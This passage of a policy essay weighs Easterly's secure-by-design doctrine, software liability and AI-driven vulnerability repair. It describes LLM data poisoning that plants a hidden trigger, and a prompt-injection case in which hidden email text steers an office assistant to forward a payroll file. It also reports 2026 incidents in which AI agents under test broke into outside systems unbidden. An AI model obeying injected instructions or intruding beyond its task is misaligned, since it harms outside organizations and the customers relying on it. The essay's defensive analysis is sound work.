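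Data poisoning happens earlier, when an attacker corrupts the material a model learns from. Souly and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that about 250 planted documents could give a model a hidden trigger, whether it had 600 million parameters or 13 billion. The trigger only made the model produce gibberish, and the largest commercial models are much bigger than those tested. A maker that discovers poisoned documents after training can't simply delete their influence and may have to retrain the model. Because customers rarely see the training data, the case for holding the maker responsible is stronger for poisoning than for most coding errors, even though poisoning is harder to repair.

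Prompt injection is a bigger problem for the doctrine, because nobody knows how to prevent it before a system is sold. Easterly accepted in 2023 that the number of vulnerabilities was "not going to go to zero", but she was talking about flaws that makers could reduce through better development and testing. Makers can still limit the damage a successful prompt injection attack causes.

### A hostile email

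Suppose a small accounting firm buys an AI office assistant that reads email, searches the firm's files and sends messages. The company that built the assistant uses another company's model. A stranger sends the firm an email with hidden text telling the assistant to find the payroll file and forward it.

The model's maker could have trained it to ignore instructions in the emails it reads. If this works 99 times out of 100, an attacker who sends one email to each of 10,000 firms using the assistant still gets about 100 payroll files. Sending 100 differently worded emails to a single firm would give the attacker about a 63% chance of getting its file, if each attempt is independent.

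The builder could have done better with an ordinary rule outside the model: while the assistant is handling an outside message, it can't open internal files or send anything unless an employee approves. The hidden instructions may still fool the model, but the file stays where it is. David C recommends this approach, which limits the assistant to the permissions of the person whose text it is reading. The rule has two drawbacks. The assistant can no longer answer a client's question from the firm's files on its own, though the firm may have bought it to do that, and an employee who has to approve fifty messages a day will soon stop reading them.

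The firm could have denied the assistant access to the payroll file or not bought the assistant, but it could not have retrained the model and probably couldn't have added the builder's rule.

By the doctrine's reasoning, the builder is mostly responsible and should deliver the assistant with the rule switched on. The model's maker should reduce the success rate of attacks as far as it can and tell builders what that rate is. The firm still has to decide how much convenience to give up, which is reasonable only if the builder has explained the risk in terms an accountant can follow. A warning deep in the terms of sale would repeat the problem of the "17,000-word contract" that Easterly complained about to Congress.

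With two companies involved, each can blame the other. Easterly made a similar criticism of cloud computing at the April 2023 hearing. Of arrangements that split security between provider and customer, she said, "If everyone's in charge, no one's in charge". She wanted cloud providers to take on most of the security burden. She did not extend the point to AI at the hearing, but dividing responsibility among a model maker, a builder and a customer can easily cause the same confusion.

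Recent official advice on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, places considerable demands on customers. CISA and five partner agencies wrote in the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) that organizations must "anticipate what could go wrong" and should consider whether a simpler solution would do. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned against giving agents overly broad access, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*. Greenberg's *NCSC Releases New Guidance on Secure Agentic AI Deployment* quotes the agency as saying that an agent is "not ready for deployment" if a customer can't understand, monitor or contain its actions.

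This is sensible advice for a bank with a security department. But the accounting firm can't monitor an agent that acts faster than its staff can read, so most small customers who applied the British test would conclude that they should wait. Few of them will wait if the assistant comes with office software they already use.

### When the AI system is the intruder

In the second half of 2026, AI agents broke into real computer systems outside the companies that were testing them. Johnson (2026), in *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation*, reported incidents involving models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and others. In many of these incidents, nobody had asked the agent to break the law or hack into anything. The targets included Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, and an Australian healthcare website.

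Security means protecting a system from attackers, such as the one behind the hostile email. In these incidents, the agents themselves were the intruders. They broke into outside organizations, which didn't have to be customers of the AI companies to be harmed.

The doctrine's wording doesn't fit this well, because its first principle makes companies responsible for what happens to their customers. Easterly's underlying argument fits much better. She argues that responsibility belongs with those best placed to prevent harm, and only the people running a test could have kept its agents away from outside systems. But she doesn't draw that inference in any of the statements above. CISA has since addressed both problems together. According to NCSC-NZ's *Careful adoption of Agentic AI Services*, the 2026 guidance covers attacks on agents as well as risks from the agents' own behaviour.

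Thallam (2026), in *With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time*, argued in Lawfare that the test environments were faulty, that the models had not outsmarted the people in charge of them, and that years-old cybersecurity standards would have prevented the failures. McKinney and Python (2026), in *EFF's AI Cybersecurity Policy Framework*, reached much the same conclusion for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, and added that the companies had not noticed most of the incidents until long afterwards. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a policy nonprofit, told a House committee in December that the incidents "trace back to human decisions". People had designed the test environments, issued the credentials and set the objectives. Chilson and the evaluation group METR have both pointed out that, in some cases, companies had deliberately lowered their technical guardrails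 for the tests.

The models' own conduct may also have mattered. A faulty test environment explains how an agent could reach outside systems, but not why it broke into them when nobody had asked it to. People set the objectives, as Chilson noted, but an agent may be able to reach an objective by lawful or unlawful means, and its training can affect which it chooses.

Thallam is probably right that a properly sealed test would have prevented these incidents, whatever the model tried to do. But a company can't seal off a product this way, because customers buy agents to act on real accounts and websites. If strangers' safety depends on every customer setting up containment correctly, makers are relying on the kind of "hardening guide" that CISA objected to in 2023. The doctrine's reasoning therefore suggests that makers should train models to behave better, as well as secure their tests.

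### Who would pay

American hacking law is hard to apply to these incidents. Under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, prosecutors have to prove that a defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorized. A company whose agent broke in without instructions can say it never intended the break-in. *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) quotes Leonard Bailey, a former head of the Justice Department's cybersecurity unit, who would not bring charges under current law. The lawyer Elimu Kajunju thought the excuse would eventually stop working, since a company that has seen its agents do this several times can hardly claim not to know they might. Paul Ohm, a law professor, told a Senate hearing that accounts of that summer's events would read like a criminal indictment if "OpenAI employee" replaced "AI agent".

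Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, have proposed a bill that would make both the developers and the operators of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking incidents (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, 1 October). Easterly's liability proposal was milder, with a safe harbor and no criminal charges. If "operator" includes a small business that switches on an agent it has bought, the bill would put some of the burden back on customers.

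Bailey doubted that rewriting the hacking law for AI would help, because such laws are supposed to apply to any technology. The objections at the December hearing were to new AI rules in general. Representative Eric Burlison wanted to know first where existing laws fall short, and worried that a regulation that took two or three years to write would arrive after the technology had changed. Chilson argued that the law can already require companies to take reasonable care when they run such tests, and wanted the Federal Trade Commission to be more aggressive. Burlison's concern about speed is reasonable, but one of the existing laws he cited was the hacking law, and prosecutors hesitate because it requires intent.

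The Hawley–Murphy bill had not become law by early December 2026, and if Congress doesn't pass it before the current term ends in January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. A bipartisan House group has outlined another bill, the SAFE AI Act, which would require AI companies to publish and follow safety frameworks or face civil penalties. Thallam suggested a more modest step, a duty to report incidents. It would begin to supply the count of failures that Easterly said cybersecurity lacked, though it would not compensate anyone.

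The European Union is further along. Its new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, counts software, including AI systems, as a product and treats the developer of an AI system as a manufacturer. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused harm, but not that the maker was careless. If the technology makes this excessively difficult, a court can presume the defect or the causal link once the claimant shows it is likely. A maker also remains liable for defects that arise later from updates under its control, and a hacker's involvement doesn't reduce what it owes. If a defective model makes another company's product defective, the injured person can claim from either company.

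Even so, the directive would do little for the accounting firm or for Hugging Face, because only individuals can claim compensation under it. An employee whose salary leaked could not claim for the loss of privacy, which EU data-protection law covers separately. The directive also exempts a maker that can show it had not yet put the product on the market or into service, which would often be true of a model still in testing.

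## AI as the repair tool: Easterly's claim that better code could end cybersecurity as we know it

When Easterly left government, there was no prospect of a liability law soon. *The End of Cybersecurity*, her October 2025 essay in Foreign Affairs, argued that technology could do part of what such a law was meant to do. She wrote that the United States has "a software quality problem" rather than a cybersecurity problem, and described antivirus programs, firewalls and intrusion detectors as an "aftermarket" that exists largely to make up for badly built products. Software makers had left decades-old code in place because rewriting it cost too much to make business sense. AI was now making it affordable to find and fix the flaws and replace the code, and she thought this could end cybersecurity "as we currently know it".

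Easterly's claim depended on government, large companies and investors changing the incentives that reward insecure products before adversaries made full use of the same technology. She also accepted that cyberspace would never be completely safe.

Two of the essay's examples show that much of the problem lies outside the code. The essay opens with the Morris worm, which crippled the early internet in 1988 by exploiting a memory-safety error and guessing weak passwords. Easterly also cites Russian intelligence officers who broke into thousands of Cisco routers and switches in 2025 through a flaw for which Cisco had released a patch in 2018. Finding and fixing that flaw did not require AI, but the patch still had to be installed on the devices.

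On 7 April 2026 the AI company Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave selected companies and open-source organizations early access to its model Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic had held the model back from general release because it was so good at finding and exploiting flaws. The newsletter Resilient Cyber lists Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation among the partners.

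Easterly responded that month with an essay calling the model the beginning of the end of cybersecurity as we know it. *The Aftermarket She Diagnosed is the Aftermarket She Prescribed*, a critique by Paranj, quotes long passages from it. Easterly wrote that the model was finding "the same categories of flaws we have seen for decades", which software makers could have prevented. She thought the flaws were easy to find but hard to remediate, a process that includes everything from diagnosing a flaw to getting it fixed on customers' machines. She wanted AI to help developers write safer software from the start, not just "clean up yesterday's insecure code more efficiently".

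Easterly had by then become head of RSAC, whose conference depends on security vendors, and she was arguing that the world should need those vendors less. Her thesis is therefore unlikely to be self-promotion, although many of the vendors now sell AI tools too. She told Sullivan and Finer (2026), in *America's Cybersecurity Crisis Starts With Software*, that she had no direct access to the models and relied on people who were using them.

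### What the model found

Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a "candidate" as any distinct crash or suspected flaw that its models produce, before anyone checks it. By 22 May, Mythos Preview had produced 23,019 candidates in more than 1,000 open-source projects and rated 6,202 of them high or critical in severity. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), human reviewers, mostly from six outside security firms, examined 1,752 of the candidates rated high or critical. They confirmed 1,587 (91%) as real flaws but agreed with the model's severity rating for only 1,094 (62%).

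Anthropic projected from this that the model had already found nearly 3,900 serious flaws in open-source code. The projection assumes that the unexamined candidates are as likely to be serious flaws as the examined ones. Most candidates were still unreviewed in October, when Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reported over 29,000 candidates, with about 6,000 reviewed by hand.

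Glasswing's partners reported more than ten thousand further serious flaws in their own software. Outsiders mostly can't check these reports, as Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Glasswing*. Mozilla's result is easier to judge. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150, over ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with an earlier Anthropic model.

Anthropic has an obvious interest in these numbers, and the security writer Bruce Schneier, in *On Anthropic's Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing*, called the launch "very much a PR play". The least flattering figure comes from curl, a widely used tool for transferring data. According to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), curl's maintainers decided that 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's newer scanning service did not describe vulnerabilities. A higher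 failure rate is unsurprising because that service leaves more of the checking to maintainers, but they still have to read every report. Even with the numbers heavily discounted for all this, the claim about discovery holds up, because the model finds real and serious flaws faster than people can confirm them.

The claim that the flaws are familiar is harder to test, because Anthropic's May figures sort them by severity, not by kind. In the policy paper *Cybersecurity in a Post-Mythos World*, Greene, Altomare and colleagues (2026), a group of former officials and security executives, agree with Easterly that such models speed up existing threats but don't create a new class of threat.

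### What people fixed

By 22 May, Anthropic had disclosed 1,596 flaws to open-source maintainers, and 97 of them (6%) had a known patch, according to the dashboard figures Coopersmith (2026) recorded at the time in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*. By 2 November, Anthropic (2026) had disclosed 5,087 flaws and knew of 629 patches (12%). The share doubled, but the number of disclosed flaws without a known patch tripled, from about 1,500 to about 4,460. Between those dates, maintainers together received about 21 reports a day and patched about three.

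In May Anthropic attributed the low share of patched flaws partly to timing, since maintainers normally get 90 days before details become public. That explanation is now weaker, because even if all 629 patches were for flaws disclosed by 22 May, more than 60% of that early group would still have had no known patch five months later. Two other explanations remain plausible. Some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, so Anthropic misses the patch. Some reports also never needed a patch. Of the flaws reported by May, Anthropic had sent 1,129 without checking them first, at the maintainers' request.

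VulnCheck, which sells data on vulnerabilities, reports a much bleaker figure, 217 fixes out of 37,966 findings. Both numbers come from the itemized ledger Anthropic publishes alongside the dashboard. Most of those findings are candidates that no maintainer had received, so the ratio is a poor measure of how fast maintainers work. The 217 may also be out of date. VulnCheck researcher Garrity (2026) noted in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* that Anthropic had not updated the ledger from May until early September.

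Companies repairing their own code did far better: business customers of another Anthropic tool patched more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. They had paid staff and needed nobody's permission, whereas several open-source maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. So Easterly was right that fixing is the harder part, and it is hardest in the volunteer-run code that other software depends on. These counts don't measure how many customers installed the patches.

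Rushing to patch software can break working systems. Between 11 and 17 November 2026, outages hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the National Security Agency, as the Associated Press reported in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*. The government and the companies said they had no evidence that the outages were linked or that a cyberattack caused them, and Microsoft said AI did not cause its outage. But organizations were racing to patch flaws that AI had found, and the US director of national intelligence attributed the NSA's outage to such patching. Although this is only one confirmed case, it illustrates why a hospital tests a patch before installing it, and why AI that writes patches in minutes may shorten the whole process much less than that speed suggests.

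### Replacing old code

Moving a program to a memory-safe language removes most of its memory-safety flaws, whereas a patch removes only one flaw. In her 2023 speech, Easterly had hoped that memory-safety flaws would nearly vanish by 2030. The obstacle was the amount of old code.

Jarred Sumner described a test of that obstacle in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026). Bun, a program for running JavaScript, consisted of about 535,000 lines of Zig, a language that leaves much of the memory management to the programmer. Claude translated it into Rust in 11 days, with one engineer supervising. Anthropic, which makes Claude, has owned Bun since December 2025, so the project also showcased its own product.

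Easterly has since proposed a $1 billion "Great Refactor Fund" for open-source code, according to the security vendor ReversingLabs. The fund builds on a 2025 idea from policy researchers Herbie Bradley and Girish Sastry, who wanted AI to translate about 100 million lines of C and C++ into Rust by 2030. Easterly wants to rewrite, formally verify or continuously secure at least that many lines by the end of 2028. At Bun's pace, a dozen engineers could translate 100 million lines in about six months.

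Translation speed is therefore no longer the main limit. Bun was a single program whose owners wanted the change, but the 100 million lines belong to many projects, some with few tests and some with maintainers who don't know Rust and would have to look after the result. Rust also lets programmers switch off some of its protections in blocks marked "unsafe", and a hasty translation can rely heavily on those blocks. The 2030 hope now looks technically possible for important programs with committed owners, but for everything else it depends on whether someone pays to check the translations.

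Formal verification goes further than ordinary testing, which runs a program on some inputs and looks for failures. In formal verification, someone states a property, such as "this function never reads outside its own memory", and writes a mathematical proof that it holds for every input the statement covers. A small, trusted program then checks each step of the proof. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years, which is why the large-scale software verification Easterly asked about in 2023 seemed far off.

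In October 2026 Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude had written machine-checked proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, in some cases after repairing bugs it found. The announcement, *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*, also shows how narrow a proof can be. One proof establishes only that single-threaded test programs built from a library for RISC-V chips can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. A real product may run several threads or accept larger inputs, which the proof doesn't cover.

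Still, this work answers a common worry about AI repair. Ronald Lewis of the software-security company Black Duck told ReversingLabs that AI might produce doubtful findings, and that fixing them with more AI might add new flaws. That can happen with ordinary patches. A proof checker, however, rejects an invalid step no matter who wrote it, so people can concentrate on whether the stated property is the one that matters.

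### Code that AI writes

Easterly's long-term goal depends on new code being better than old code, and the evidence for that is much less encouraging. In 2025, the security company Veracode gave more than 100 models 80 coding tasks, each with both secure and insecure solutions. The models' code contained a known type of security flaw in 45% of cases. Larger models were better than small ones at writing code that worked, but their code was little more secure.

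In December 2025 Songwen Zhao and colleagues published *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, which tested coding agents on 200 requests for new features in real projects. The best-performing agent, using Claude Sonnet 4, produced working code for 61% of the requests, but code that was both working and secure for only 10.5%. The researchers had picked requests where human programmers had introduced a vulnerability, so the figure can't show how AI compares with people. Both studies also tested models that are now well out of date, and today's may do considerably better. But a model that can find a flaw may still write it, particularly when the user asks only for a working feature. Software makers would have to demand security from their coding tools, much as Easterly wanted customers to demand it from software makers.

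Paranj thinks she overlooks this stage. Glasswing finds flaws after the code has shipped, so in Paranj's view it is "a faster aftermarket" and not the end of one. Paranj would rather write rules that a machine enforces on every code change. For example, if an AI model finds a SQL injection flaw, a person writes a rule against building database commands by pasting in a user's text. An automatic check then rejects any new code that breaks the rule, so nobody has to find that kind of flaw again.

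This is a good way to use the findings, and it matches what CISA asked of software makers under Easterly. It is only partly fair as a criticism of her, because she said outright that cleaning up old code wasn't enough, and rewriting in Rust prevents flaws in the way Paranj recommends. Paranj also concedes that people are bad at writing such rules and that most organizations haven't done it. Nor would rules for new code repair the billions of lines already in use. The criticism applies better to Glasswing, whose published counts cover flaws found and patched, not classes of flaw eliminated.

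### Breaches without a coding error

Paranj's other, more damaging objection is that an AI model that reads source code can't detect that a customer left a storage folder open to the public or gave an old account too much access. TrustedSec, a security consultancy, similarly argues in *Mythos Memory Loss and the Part Infosec Keeps Missing* that most organizations' bigger problems are stolen credentials, phishing, known vulnerabilities and networks that intruders can move through too easily.

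Verizon's 2025 report on data breaches found that attackers got in by exploiting a vulnerability in about 20% of the breaches it studied and by using stolen or guessed credentials in about 22%. Even if AI had removed every coding flaw, attackers would still have had a way in for most of the breaches in the report.

Part of Easterly's answer is already in the doctrine, which covers default settings as well as code. A maker that requires MFA blocks many logins with stolen passwords, and one that makes storage folders private by default prevents many careless exposures. But AI repair does little to improve these defaults. Makers could have changed them years ago at modest cost, so the high cost of rewriting old code can't explain why they didn't.

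The share of breaches that begin with a software flaw could also rise. An article in Lawfare argues that AI could bring back the mass exploitation of the early 2000s, when worms such as Code Red and SQL Slammer spread through insecure Microsoft software and defeated even a bank with good security practices. It cites an estimate of more than $250 billion in losses between 1999 and 2004, in 2025 dollars. If mass exploitation returns, past breach figures would understate the value of better code.

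### The head start

Easterly sees AI as useful to attackers as well as defenders. In November 2025 she told a futures-industry audience that it was both the most powerful defensive tool and the fastest-moving threat (FIA's *Easterly*, 2025). In May 2026 she expected adversaries to have models like Mythos Preview within a year. She also expected "some significant disruption" before ransomware became "a shocking anomaly" in two or three years.

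Others expect the interval to be worse than she does. The security executives Kevin Mandia, Alex Stamos and Morgan Adamski told Otto that attackers would have the advantage for about two years. Security Boulevard's *The Treatment Was Successful. Unfortunately the Patient Died* (2026) grants that Easterly may be right about the eventual outcome but raises concerns about who will survive until then. Defenders have to assess, test and install every patch, and missing a single flaw can let an attacker in.

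Early tests support the concern but don't settle it. Resilient Cyber reported that Mythos Preview completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in three of ten attempts in a test by Britain's AI Security Institute. The test had no human defenders. The newsletter also covered an experiment by the security company AISLE, in which all eight models tested, including a tiny one, recognized the best-known flaw that Mythos Preview had found in the FreeBSD operating system. AISLE had shown them the relevant code, which made the task far easier than finding the flaw among millions of lines.

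Attacks on the flaws Anthropic found have been rare so far. By 9 November, VulnCheck had counted 442 catalog entries crediting the company and knew of attackers exploiting only two. The low count is reassuring about the disclosure process, but it excludes flaws that attackers find with their own models and keep secret. Easterly's date for ransomware's decline is the weakest part of her forecast. It requires software makers to write the fixes and customers to install them within two or three years. In the open-source code that outsiders can measure, known patches fix only about an eighth of the flaws reported to maintainers.

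### Cheaper repair and the case for liability

The worked example of a program with 10,000 customers suggests that legislators would have just as much reason to make companies pay for flaws if AI made software safer by itself, though they may see less. If AI cuts the maker's work to a tenth, an attempt to prevent a flaw takes 40 hours and writing a patch takes 15, while customers still spend 30,000 hours installing the patch. If one attempt in 20 succeeds, each attempt saves customers 1,500 hours on average and saves the maker less than one hour of patching. A maker that owes its customers nothing still has no financial reason to spend the 40 hours.

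Cheap repair arguably strengthens the legal case for liability. American courts judging negligence usually weigh the cost of a precaution against the harm it would have prevented, so a company that declined to run an inexpensive scan has a weak defense. Easterly still told Sullivan and Finer in May that a liability regime could make the most difference.

She was less consistent about AI companies in the same interview. She said AI labs "have a real burden they should be bearing" to build their systems securely. But she also praised Anthropic and OpenAI for limiting access to their strongest cyber models, and said they did so only because they believed it was right. Her own doctrine gives reason to doubt this, since it explains companies' behaviour by what they gain. Restricting access brought Anthropic a great deal of publicity, as Schneier observed, and close ties to some of the world's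 largest technology companies.

Under Easterly's proposal, the United States and its allies would set up a fund with AI companies as anchor contributors, because firms whose models find flaws on an industrial scale should "help industrialize vulnerability remediation". Denis Calderone of the consultancy Suzu Labs told ReversingLabs that Anthropic had committed $100 million in usage credits to Glasswing but only $4 million to open-source remediation. The criticism is fair, because maintainers short of time need money and reviewers more than another scan.

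The proposal would also change who pays. The White House's 2023 liability plan put the burden on companies that sell products containing open-source code. The fund would seek money first from AI companies, which didn't write most of that code or sell most of those products but have made the code's flaws much cheaper to find.
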